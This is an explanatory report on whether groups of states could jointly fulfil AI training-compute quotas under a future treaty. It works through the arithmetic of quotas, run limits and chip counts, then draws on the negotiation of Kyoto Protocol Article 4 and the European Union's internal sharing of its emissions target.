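# Joint fulfilment of AI compute quotas: whether groups of states may combine their allowances

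## Compute quotas, the run limit and what pooling changes

Under joint fulfilment, several states count as complying with a treaty if their combined total stays within the sum of their limits. The idea comes from climate law. Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, allowed countries to meet their targets as a group, and the European Union used this provision. A future treaty might give each state an allowance of computing power for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some allowances would be too small to train anything near the state of the art, and the states holding them might ask to combine them and use them in one shared facility.

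No treaty in force in late 2026 appears to give states compute allowances, so evidence about pooling comes from treaties on other subjects, draft AI agreements and arithmetic. The obvious comparison is with greenhouse gas emissions, but with computing power, unlike emissions, it matters a great deal whether states spread the total out or use it all in one place.

### Why treaty proposals count operations

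Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers that computers use for scientific work. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or data centre is a rate, in FLOP per second. The two are related as distance is to speed. The distinction matters because drafters can write a limit in either, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*.

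During training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Training takes more compute than any other part of development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A developer can estimate a run's FLOP count before starting because it depends on the size of the model, the amount of data, the training method and the number of passes over the data.

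Governments worry about what a finished AI system can do, but treaty proposals count the compute used to build it, because capability tends to rise with compute and compute is much easier to find and measure. Sastry and colleagues write that the general performance of large language models improves predictably as developers apply more compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put it more strongly in June 2026, saying that "scaling laws" predict an exponential increase in general cognitive ability as computing power grows. The laws in the research literature are narrower. They relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, which falls by a roughly constant proportion each time compute rises by a constant factor. The link between lower error and a dangerous skill, such as planning a cyberattack, is looser, and nobody can predict from these laws alone whether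 a model will have that skill.

Sastry and colleagues point to four properties of compute. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Suppliers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can very easily copy data, code and trained models. Compute is easy to count, report and verify. Very few firms make the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten name the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC as the manufacturer of almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms as the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Ease of counting matters most for a system of national allowances, because states can only combine allowances measured in a unit that can be added together.

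Compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous an AI system is. Better algorithms get a more capable system out of the same number of FLOP, and specialised models can be dangerous with very little compute. Sastry and colleagues list both among the limits of governing AI through compute. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on the possibility that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities will fall, which would let more actors break an agreement and make enforcement harder. A FLOP limit that was right when a treaty was signed may be far too loose three years later, so any treaty of this sort would need a procedure for lowering it.

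### A limit on the total and a limit on each run

A compute quota is the amount of training compute a treaty would allow one state in a given period, such as a year. An aggregate cap is the sum of all quotas, or the total the treaty allows a group. A run limit, or frontier limit, is the most compute any single training run may use, whoever carries it out.

Suppose three states each hold a quota of 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year under a treaty with a run limit of 10^27 FLOP. None of them can reach the run limit alone, but their quotas total 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so if they pool, they can carry out one run at the limit and have 2 × 10^26 FLOP left over. Without the run limit, they could put the whole 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP into one run, three times the size of any run a single member could carry out. Pooling would not change the total compute that the treaty permits.

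More generally, suppose n states have quotas q1 to qn and no run may exceed a limit L. The largest run a state can do alone is the smaller of its quota and L. The largest run the pooled group can do is the smaller of q1 + ... + qn and L. Pooling therefore keeps the total quota the same but can raise the size of the largest run.

The climate damage from carbon dioxide depends on total emissions, not on how much the largest emitter releases. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Portugal warms the planet as much as a tonne from Germany. A group of countries can therefore shift emissions among its members, within a fixed total, without doing the climate extra harm.

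One training run of 10^27 FLOP may produce a more dangerous system than ten runs of 10^26, although the total compute is the same. If ability grows with the compute that goes into a single model, the ten smaller runs yield ten models of roughly equal ability, and having all ten is not the same as having the more capable model that the larger run would produce. At least part of the harm therefore depends on the size of the largest run.

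Enriched uranium is a closer comparison than carbon, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between uranium and compute. Ten pieces of enriched uranium, each well below the critical mass and kept far apart, cannot sustain a chain reaction, but a single piece of their combined weight may. The analogy is limited in a way that matters for drafting, because physicists can calculate a critical mass and AI researchers have no equivalent figure. Whoever sets a run limit therefore has to judge where on a gradual scale to place it.

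The contrast with carbon is not absolute, because some of the harm from AI does add up. Ten capable systems held by ten different actors offer more chances of misuse or accident than one. The experiments that lead to better algorithms also use compute, so a lower total may slow progress across the board. There is therefore a case for an aggregate cap even where a strict run limit exists. The comparison of 10^27 with 10^26 is also uncertain, because a smaller run with better methods can beat a larger one with worse methods.

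Let D be the amount of compute at which a run starts to produce systems that the parties regard as too dangerous. Pooling matters when D lies between the largest single quota and the combined total, which for the three states above means between 4 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27. If D is below every member's own quota, each member could build such a system alone and pooling adds little, while if D is above the combined total, even the group cannot build one. Algorithmic progress lowers D over time, so a coalition that was harmless when the treaty came into force can become able to reach D by pooling, even if no member changes its behaviour. A run limit below D prevents this, provided that it applies to groups as well as single states and that someone lowers it as D falls.

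Such a limit also needs a definition of one run. Developers keep training a model after the main run ends, through "enhancements" such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Ten states could exploit this by training the same weights in turn, each using 10^26 FLOP. On paper they would have carried out ten runs of 10^26 FLOP, but they would end up with one model trained on 10^27. The sensible rule counts all the compute that has gone into a model, including what earlier owners used.

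### From FLOP to chips and days

AI hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total performance. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, a figure that allows for the time chips spend waiting for data and for one another. This estimate is rounded and somewhat generous, and real runs can fall well short of it.

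Together, 100,000 such chips perform 10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second. A run of 10^27 FLOP then takes 10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days |

A state with 10,000 chips would need more than three years for a run that ten such states, with their chips in one place, could finish in under four months. The chips have to work together, and Sastry and colleagues note that developers typically concentrate them in large data centres because communication over distance reduces efficiency. This is why states might want to share a facility as well as combine their quotas on paper. Combining quotas on paper can have a similar effect, however, if several states transfer their unused quotas to one member that already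 owns a large data centre.

Size also affects whether inspectors can detect a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts of power, and they report that satellites reliably detect facilities above that size but might miss smaller ones. A facility at that threshold could complete 10^26 FLOP in about four months. They also cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to a company and attributed a further 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown holders.

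They conclude that, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden facilities fails first, while control over known facilities holds up. In the worst case, the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to every chip in it from a single point. This is an argument for pooling on grounds other than fairness, since inspectors would find one shared data centre easier to watch than ten small ones. But the shared centre could also break the limit much sooner. A coalition with 100,000 chips that has just completed a permitted run of 10^27 could exceed the limit by a tenth by running its chips for another twelve days. A member with 10,000 chips would need over three years just to reach the limit, and inspectors would have that long to notice.

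### Training limits in the politics of late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies slow how fast they improve the most capable models. He said this did not mean halting training. The last step of his plan was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he said verifying compliance would be a serious difficulty. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, supported the proposal.

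President Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown within two days, telling reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Amodei himself had conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable, according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Garekar (2026) judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

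Washington has also resisted the institutions that a quota system would need. Stan (2026) reported on 1 September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, that a White House official said the United States would press members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*). But after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the same summit, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both wanted moderate regulation for safety (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The specific point that his Treasury secretary described, that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, is a rule about use and would not limit anyone's training.

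The companies, meanwhile, have moved towards limits on capability rather than compute. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for American legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said lawmakers could slow the frontier either by capping the compute that companies devote to expanding capabilities or by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. He prefers the thresholds but gave no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* notes. On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

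If governments followed the companies and adopted capability thresholds, the question of joint fulfilment would largely disappear. A capability threshold, like a run limit, applies to each model regardless of who builds it, so there are no national shares to combine. States also cannot add up capability as they can FLOP. However, capability is harder to measure. OpenAI proposes to gauge progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. The international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten survey still rely largely on control of the hardware.

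Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than the companies. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). A total ban would also leave states with no allowances to pool.

Britain is the most active government on the international side. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards as human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. None of them limits compute. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the plan as a regulatory coalition of the willing, and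 Britain as unable to compete with the United States or China in compute. If a treaty ever allocated quotas, a country in that position would be a natural candidate for a bubble, the informal name for a group of states under joint fulfilment.

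## Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol and the dispute over it

In the 1997 climate talks, "the bubble" meant the European Union's plan to meet one emissions target as a group of fifteen countries, with some cutting deeply while others emitted more. Japan, Australia and the United States opposed the plan for most of that year. The dispute led to Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol, which lets any industrialised countries with targets, not just European ones, pool them.

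The Protocol added binding emission limits to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) for the industrialised and former communist countries listed in the Convention's Annex I. Annex B of the Protocol sets each country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. A country's assigned amount is the tonnes of greenhouse gas it may emit in the commitment period from 2008 to 2012. It equals that percentage of base-year emissions multiplied by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and has a limit of 92 per cent may emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. Article 3 requires countries to keep within their assigned amounts "individually or jointly", and Article 4 governs the joint route.

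### The six paragraphs

The UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) is the chairman's final draft, dated 10 December. Governments adopted Article 4 the next day with only editorial changes.

Under paragraph 1 of Article 4, a group complies if its members' combined emissions stay within their combined assigned amounts. The members' agreement must state how much each of them may emit. In the table, three countries each start with 460 million tonnes, and A accepts a deep cut so that C's emissions can grow.

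| Country | Amount under Annex B | Share under the agreement | Emissions, outcome 1 | Emissions, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 460 | 375 | 400 | 400 |
| B | 460 | 460 | 460 | 460 |
| C | 460 | 545 | 500 | 540 |
| Group | 1,380 | 1,380 | 1,360 | 1,400 |

In outcome 1 the group is 20 million tonnes under its total, so all three countries comply. A has emitted 25 million tonnes more than it agreed with its partners, and C has emitted 40 million more than Annex B would have allowed it alone, but neither matters under the treaty.

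In outcome 2 the group is 20 million tonnes over its target. Under the fallback liability in paragraph 5, each member of a group that misses its target is responsible for its own level in the agreement, not its original figure in Annex B. A is therefore 25 million tonnes over, while C is not in breach, although it has emitted 80 million tonnes more than its Annex B amount. A's excess is larger than the group's because C's 5 million spare tonnes count towards the group's total but not towards A's share.

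Schiele's *The European Union and quantified emission limitation and reduction commitments* describes the penalties that governments agreed later. A country loses 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne it emits over its current one, and it may no longer sell allowances. A country that exceeded its allowance by 25 million tonnes would lose 32.5 million tonnes from the next.

Paragraph 6 makes a second party responsible when the group acts through a regional economic integration organisation, the treaty term for a body such as the European Union that can join a treaty alongside its member states. If the organisation is itself a party to the Protocol, each member is responsible for its notified level "individually, and together with" the organisation. In 1997 the organisation was the European Community, the part of the Union that could legally conclude treaties. If A had belonged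 to the Community, other governments could have held either of them responsible for A's 25 million tonnes, an arrangement lawyers call joint and several liability.

Under paragraph 2, the members notify the treaty secretariat of their agreement on the day they deposit their ratifications, and the secretariat passes the terms on to the other countries. Paragraph 3 keeps the agreement in force for the whole commitment period. Countries that ratify before the period begins must therefore choose their partners and shares before they know what their emissions will be. If one of them finds in 2011 that it is about to miss its target, it cannot then form a group with a neighbour that has allowance to spare.

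Paragraph 4 also keeps existing commitments unchanged if an organisation gains or loses members after the adoption of the Protocol. A country that joined the European Union in 2004, for example, could not add its spare emissions allowance to the group's total for 2008 to 2012.

None of Article 4's six paragraphs requires the members of a group to be neighbours, belong to an organisation or ask anyone's permission. The members need only be "Parties included in Annex I". According to the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), that definition also covers a country outside the list that has volunteered to take on the same obligations under the Convention.

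### From Montreal to Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, already had a similar clause on group totals. Article 2(8) lets the member states of a regional economic integration organisation meet their limits on consumption of those chemicals jointly, if their combined consumption stays within the combined limit. They must inform the secretariat of the terms, and the organisation and all its members must be parties to the protocol. Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol is also open to groups of states that do not belong to a common organisation.

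The Union's early drafts were simpler. They repeated the phrase "individually or jointly" from the 1992 Convention and added the standard clauses on how such an organisation joins a treaty. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a history written under contract to the UN climate secretariat, describes how the dispute grew after March 1997. That month the Union proposed that industrialised countries cut their emissions by 15 per cent, and revealed how its own members would divide the Union's cut among themselves.

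The internal targets ranged from a cut of 25 per cent for Austria, Denmark and Germany to an increase of 40 per cent for Portugal. Schiele explains that Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain had refused a uniform cut because they feared it would hold back their economic development. Without an internal deal, the Union could not have offered an ambitious common figure. It therefore entered the talks asking other countries to accept a uniform target that some of its own members had refused.

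Other governments wanted to know whom they could hold to account if the Union missed its target. The Community and its member states shared the power to make climate policy, and outsiders could not easily tell how it was divided. Australia proposed legal text that would make the Community solely responsible for its target if it had enough power to deliver it. Otherwise, the treaty would list only the member states' targets, and each state would be responsible for its own. Australia also wanted the meeting of the parties to approve and review the internal arrangements.

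The Union was slow to respond. In the summer Australia and Japan complained again about the unclear division of powers, and the chairman of the negotiations, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, asked the Union to submit wording early. Luxembourg's minister Johny Lahure, whose country held the Union's presidency, replied that only the environment ministers could decide, and they would not meet until October. The Union then produced a text that would have let members change the distribution during a commitment period simply by notifying the secretariat. Australia, Japan and the United States objected to this and to the lack of any provision on new members.

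At Kyoto in December, Estrada gave the matter to a Norwegian negotiator, Harald Dovland. His group agreed on the principle of the bubble and on who would be responsible if the states in a bubble missed their joint target, but could not settle the rest. UNFCCC's *Non-paper by the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1997), dated 7 December, sets out the two rival versions. A loose coalition of industrialised countries outside the Union, including Japan, the United States, Canada and Australia, supported the second.

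| Issue | The Union's version | The rival version | Final draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | At ratification or later, but at least five years before the period ends | At ratification | At ratification |
| Duration | Life of the Protocol, unless members amend or end the agreement | The commitment period | The commitment period |
| Approval by other parties | None | Meeting of the parties must approve | None |
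| New members of the organisation | No rule | No effect on existing commitments | No effect on existing commitments |
| Shifting targets between members | No limit | A percentage limit, left blank | No limit |
| A member's internal share | Matters if the group fails | Legally binding in any case | Matters if the group fails |

Estrada wrote the compromise himself. In Depledge's account, each side got what it needed: the coalition won a fixed duration that would hold even if the Union's membership changed, and the Union got the approval requirement removed.

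The Kyoto negotiators dropped the percentage limit at the same time. It would have capped each member's obligation at a set percentage of the cut listed for it in Annex B. Read literally, this would have restricted the countries making extra cuts. If every member's listed cut had been the 15 per cent that the Union was proposing, Germany's planned 25 per cent cut would have been 167 per cent of its listed cut, and any limit below that would have blocked the plan. The limit would also have restricted countries that were allowed to emit more, such as Portugal, because they could do so only if other members emitted less. This was the closest the negotiators came to a concentration limit, which is a ceiling on how much of a group's total any one member may hold.

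### The case that Japan and the United States made

Although the legal drafting took place in private, the political argument was public. The Irish Times' *`Bubble' bursts amicable facade at climate conference* reported a press conference at which Toshiaki Tanabe, the head of the Japanese delegation, said the bubble would disadvantage Japan. Britain and Germany would make deep cuts, while countries such as Ireland, which had an internal target of plus 15 per cent, could emit more. Japan therefore wanted the Union to accept a higher target than other industrialised countries, for the sake of "equity and transparency".

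Pierre Gramegna, Luxembourg's ambassador, said the Union would not accept this, for political and economic reasons. He asked how its governments could tell their people and industry that they had taken on a higher target than anyone else. He said the Union had explained its arrangement "again and again", and that he regretted seeing the host country lead the offensive. Tanabe said he felt quite offended.

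The American delegation then told reporters it shared Japan's concerns. Melinda Kimble, the acting assistant secretary of state who led it, said the bubble raised questions of transparency and accountability. The Americans also complained that the Union was setting different targets for its members while denying them to everyone else. They had raised much the same objections when the conference opened. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), the United States listed at that time the economic advantage the bubble gave the Union, the breadth of the differences between its members, and the accountability of individual member states.

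These are separate complaints, and Tanabe's point about disadvantage is weaker than it looks. Every extra tonne allowed to Ireland had to be given up by another member, such as Germany or Britain, so European industry as a whole could not emit more in total. A Japanese steelmaker competing with a Spanish one might still have objected. The Union also benefited from being able to make cuts wherever among its members they were cheapest, while a country acting alone could do that only within its own borders.

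The complaint about double standards was fair while the Union demanded uniform cuts from others. India Environment Portal's *High anxiety* (1997) reported that the Union gave up this demand over the weekend before 8 December, provided that it, the United States and Japan took on comparable commitments. The final list had cuts of 8 per cent for the Union, 7 for the United States and 6 for Japan, no change for Russia, and increases of 8 per cent for Australia and 10 for Iceland. Once targets differed from country to country, the objection that only Europeans could have different ones lost most of its force. Japan did see the Union take the highest target of the three, though by a small margin and well below the 15 per cent the Union had first offered.

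Accountability was the more serious concern, and paragraphs 2, 5 and 6 address it reasonably well. Other governments learn each member's share when the group ratifies, and they know whom to hold responsible if the group misses its target. Transparency improved less. Annex B lists the same 8 per cent cut for each of the Union's members and, as World Bank (1997) noted in a memorandum that December, does not show their internal agreement. The real figures were in a separate document.

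### An American bubble with Russia

When the Americans complained, the Union suggested that they form a bubble with Canada and Mexico, their partners in the North American Free Trade Agreement. The Irish Times reported that the United States initially proposed a bubble with Russia instead, while India Environment Portal credited the idea to Russia, which wanted to include all the industrialised countries outside the Union. Russia had certainly pressed for a "big bubble" covering every industrialised country, and Estrada's draft of 9 December set out a collective cut of 5 per cent that those countries could meet individually or jointly. Within hours he explained that the text still had to make each country responsible for its own target.

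Russia was an attractive partner because its emissions had fallen when its economy collapsed. India Environment Portal, citing the World Energy Council, put emissions in Russia and in central and eastern Europe at 31 per cent below their 1990 level. Suppose the United States emitted 100 units a year in 1990 and Russia emitted 50. The targets that the conference eventually adopted would allow them 93 and 50 units respectively, or 143 together. If Russian emissions stayed 31 per cent below their 1990 level, Russia would emit 34.5 units and leave 15.5 unused. The United States could then emit 108.5 units, 8.5 per cent more than in 1990, and the two countries would still meet their joint target.

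European delegates called these unused tonnes "hot air" and objected that Russia had done nothing to earn them, since its emissions had already fallen when its factories closed. If the United States met its own target, the pair would emit 127.5 units without the bubble, but could emit 143 with it. Pooling can therefore raise actual emissions, even within a fixed total, by giving an unused quota to a state that will use it.

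The Union's objection is incomplete, because the Protocol also let a country carry an unused part of its assigned amount forward to later periods. If the Americans had not used Russia's spare tonnes, Russia could have kept them and emitted more after 2012. The objection is strongest if later negotiators would have responded to the surplus by setting Russia a tougher target. Otherwise the bubble would mostly have changed when the tonnes were emitted and by which country.

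By the end of the conference, the American proposal had become a trading scheme. Schoon's *Kyoto Summit* described a "club" of the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose members would receive quotas and sell whatever they did not need. The Americans said that the club's members could make deeper cuts together than they could offer separately. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kyoto conference yields treaty U.S. Congress likely to reject* reported that Stuart Eizenstat, an American under-secretary of state, called it a "trading umbrella" and that other countries would be free to join.

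In a bubble, the members fix their shares in advance, and compliance depends on their combined total. In a trading scheme, each country still has to meet its own limit, and a purchase raises the buyer's limit by as much as it lowers the seller's. The two arrangements have nearly the same effect on an unused quota. The American version had one advantage for the seller, Russia, which would be paid and badly needed foreign currency.

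John Prescott, Britain's deputy prime minister, admitted that it would be difficult for the European Union to oppose a greenhouse gas club when it already had one. Analysts quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal thought the two arrangements were more or less the same, although the Union's members could not trade with one another under theirs. The United States answered the charge that it would buy its way out of cutting emissions by promising to make most of its cuts at home.

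The Union had also just given up its best defence against a bubble between the United States and Russia by insisting on deleting the approval requirement in the rival version of Article 4. That requirement would have let the meeting of the parties reject such a bubble. The final text would have allowed it, as long as the two countries notified their agreement when they ratified. After the committee adopted the article, Samoa's ambassador, speaking for the small island states, said that the conference had not dealt properly with hot air and that large-scale evasion was possible. He accepted Article 4 believing that only the Union would use it, but the article does not guarantee that.

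The United States never ratified the Protocol, and no such bubble formed. The argument about Russia's spare emissions allowance moved to the rules on emissions trading, which negotiators at Kyoto had left for later. In 1998 The Independent's *How much hot air should we allow the Americans to buy?* still reported resentment at how much the United States hoped to buy.

### Did the Community owe a second 8 per cent?

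One dispute about Article 4 surfaced only after the Protocol was in force. Annex B lists a cut of 8 per cent for the European Community and for each of its fifteen member states. The Protocol does not explain how these entries relate to each other. On the usual reading, the Community's figure is the combined total of its members' obligations. Schiele argued in 2010 that the text also supports a reading in which the Community owes 8 per cent of its own on top of its members' 8 per cent, or 16 per cent altogether.

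Schiele concedes that nobody in the Union intended this, and bases her case on the wording and on what the Community did afterwards. A separate entry in a list of commitments looks like a separate commitment. The Community also notified the secretariat that it would fulfil its commitment jointly with its members, as European Commission (2001) had proposed. Schiele points out that it had no need to do so if its entry was only a summary.

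She adds that the enforcement branch of the Protocol's compliance committee, which would judge the matter, tended to stick closely to the text. For example, under the emissions trading rules, countries that the branch had examined and cleared could start trading at once, while countries that had raised no doubts might have to wait 16 months. The branch considered correcting this gap but decided to stay within its written mandate.

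If the branch had accepted the stricter reading and the Union had cut emissions by exactly 8 per cent, the Community would have missed its target by 8 percentage points. At 1.3 tonnes for every tonne of excess, it would have lost allowances equal to 10.4 per cent of base-year emissions for each year of the period.

Schiele herself reports much of the considerable evidence on the other side. The Union had negotiated as a single entity throughout, and its October 1997 draft contained no separate target for the Community. The members' shares of the cuts added up to 8 per cent. In its 2006 report to the secretariat, the Community assumed a single target, and the UN experts who reviewed the report agreed. None of the legal commentators she quotes arrives at 16 per cent, though they disagree on whether the Community has a target of its own.

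The arithmetic also counts against her. Article 3 sets ceilings on emissions and does not require cuts to be added together. The Community has no territory apart from that of its members, so its emissions are their emissions. When the members' total falls to 92 per cent of the base year, both they and the Community are within their ceilings. The two ceilings cover the same tonnes, so they do not combine into a ceiling of 84 per cent. The prevailing view is therefore probably right, even on a strict reading of the text.

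Schiele advised the Community to ask the other parties to amend Annex B, or at least to add a footnote. The Union had requested a footnote on the last night in Kyoto, to record that it would meet its commitments under Article 4. Delegates agreed to put the statement in the conference report instead. A footnote still appeared in the final text, which according to Depledge was a mistake.

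## The European Union's shared emissions target, 2008 to 2020

At Kyoto the Union agreed to a common cut of 8 per cent, about half of what it had offered, and its members had to divide the cut again. Environment ministers agreed on the shares in June 1998. The Council, in which the member governments sit, wrote them into law in April 2002 as Decision 2002/358/EC. UNFCCC's *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States* (2002) reproduces the decision. The Community and its fifteen members then ratified the Protocol on the same day and sent the secretariat identical notices of their agreement.

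The percentages in the table come from that decision, and the tonnages come from European Commission (2010). The last column compares each tonnage with what the member could have emitted if all fifteen had made the same 8 per cent cut.

| Member state | Target against base year (%) | Allowed emissions, 2008–2012 (million tonnes) | Difference from a uniform 8% cut (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
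| Luxembourg | −28 | 47 | −13 |
| Denmark | −21 | 274 | −45 |
| Germany | −21 | 4,868 | −801 |
| Austria | −13 | 344 | −20 |
| United Kingdom | −12.5 | 3,396 | −175 |
| Belgium | −7.5 | 674 | +4 |
| Italy | −6.5 | 2,416 | +39 |
| Netherlands | −6 | 1,001 | +21 |
| Finland | 0 | 355 | +28 |
| France | 0 | 2,820 | +226 |
| Sweden | +4 | 375 | +43 |
| Ireland | +13 | 314 | +58 |
| Spain | +15 | 1,666 | +333 |
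| Greece | +25 | 669 | +177 |
| Portugal | +27 | 382 | +105 |
| Sum of the members | −8.1 | 19,602 | −19 |

The Community's own total was 19,621 million tonnes, so the members promised one another very slightly more than the treaty required.

### A formula, then a negotiation

The members had been trying to divide an emissions target since the early 1990s. In 1991 the Commission, the Union's executive, suggested a cut of 5 per cent for Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, an increase of 15 per cent for the poorest members and no change for the rest. According to *Implications of EU Enlargement on the EU Greenhouse Gas "Bubble"* (Michaelowa and Betz, 2001), France, Italy and Britain refused. Another proposal failed in late 1996.

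The Dutch government, which was about to take over the Union's rotating presidency, had meanwhile hired researchers at Utrecht University to work out a reasonable share for each country. Two of them describe the method in *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change* (Phylipsen and Blok, 2013). The researchers called it the triptych, after paintings in three panels, because it splits a country's emissions into three parts, each with its own rule that applies to every country.

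For power stations, the method set a minimum share for renewable energy and a maximum share for coal and oil, and left decisions on nuclear power to each government. Michaelowa and Betz report that the researchers assumed a 70 per cent reduction in coal and oil. Such a rule requires far more change in Denmark, which burned a lot of coal, than in France, which got most of its electricity from nuclear plants.

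The researchers assumed that output in heavy industry, such as steel and chemicals, would grow by 1.2 per cent a year everywhere, while energy efficiency would improve by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent a year. Industrial emissions would then stay level or fall by about 4 per cent between 1995 and 2010. Having many steelworks therefore did not oblige a country to make a deeper cut.

The third part, which covered homes, transport, offices, farms and light industry, took account of relative wealth. The researchers assumed that emissions per head in this part would reach the same level in every member state by 2030. A country's allowance per head for 2010 was the average of its own 1990 level and that common level, because 2010 is halfway between 1990 and 2030. If the common level were 4 tonnes, a poor country that emitted 2 tonnes per head in 1990 could rise to 3 by 2010, while a rich one that emitted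 6 would have to come down to 5. Multiplying the allowance per head by the expected population gives the total allowance in tonnes.

Each country's target was the sum of its three allowances, and governments could make their cuts wherever they liked. At a workshop in Zeist, the Netherlands, in January 1997, the researchers showed the results to negotiators and recalculated them on the spot when someone raised a special circumstance, such as a country's reliance on peat. The negotiators also stated anonymously what they thought each country should contribute.

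The members' earlier offers had added up to a cut of only 3 per cent. In March 1997 ministers agreed on shares that added up to about 10 per cent, and left the other 5 percentage points of their common offer for later. Phylipsen and Blok give much of the credit to their method and the workshops. They were judging their own work, but the change within a few months was large.

The method had less influence on the final figures. Britain held the presidency when the members renegotiated in 1998, and Phylipsen and Blok write that it did not use their updated calculations. Instead, it adjusted the shares mainly according to which countries seemed to have conceded least in the previous round. Of the fifteen final targets, only those of Austria, Denmark, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands fall within the ranges that Michaelowa and Betz list for the original triptych calculations. Greece's target,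 a 25 per cent increase, is furthest from its range, which ran from a 2 per cent cut to a 2 per cent increase. The comparison is rough, because the original calculations covered only carbon dioxide and the final targets cover six gases.

The European Commission describes the targets as tailored to the members' relative wealth. This fits the four largest increases, which went to Portugal, Greece, Spain and Ireland, and it fits Luxembourg's deep cut. It does not explain why Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 per cent while France did not have to cut at all. The mix of energy sources and the structure of industry, which the decision mentions along with expected economic growth, explain this difference better.

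### What Portugal's increase cost Germany

Portugal emitted 60.1 million tonnes in its base year and Germany 1,232.4 million. The table shows how much each could emit over five years if both cut emissions by 8 per cent, and how those amounts change if Portugal may instead increase its emissions by 27 per cent and Germany alone makes up the difference.

| | Both cut by 8% (million tonnes) | Portugal at +27%, Germany pays (million tonnes) |
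|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 276.7 | 381.9 |
| Germany | 5,669.2 | 5,563.9 |
| Total | 5,945.9 | 5,945.9 (rounded) |

Portugal gains 105.3 million tonnes and Germany loses the same amount. Portugal's target loosens by 35 percentage points, but Germany's cut deepens only from 8 to 9.7 per cent, because Germany emitted about twenty times as much. A large member can therefore loosen a small member's target substantially with only a small change to its own.

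Germany accepted a cut of 21 per cent. This released 801 million tonnes, which covered Portugal's increase and left nearly 700 million tonnes for other members. Germany and Britain together provided 976 million of the 1,054 million tonnes given up by the five countries with above-average cuts. Spain received the most, followed by France, which had a target of no change instead of the 8 per cent cut it would otherwise have faced.

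Much of the German and British reduction had little to do with climate policy. Michaelowa and Betz attribute it to luck, namely German reunification and the switch from coal to gas in British power stations after the government opened the electricity market. European delegates' objection to Russia's "hot air" therefore also applies to part of the extra emissions that the German and British reductions allowed their partners.

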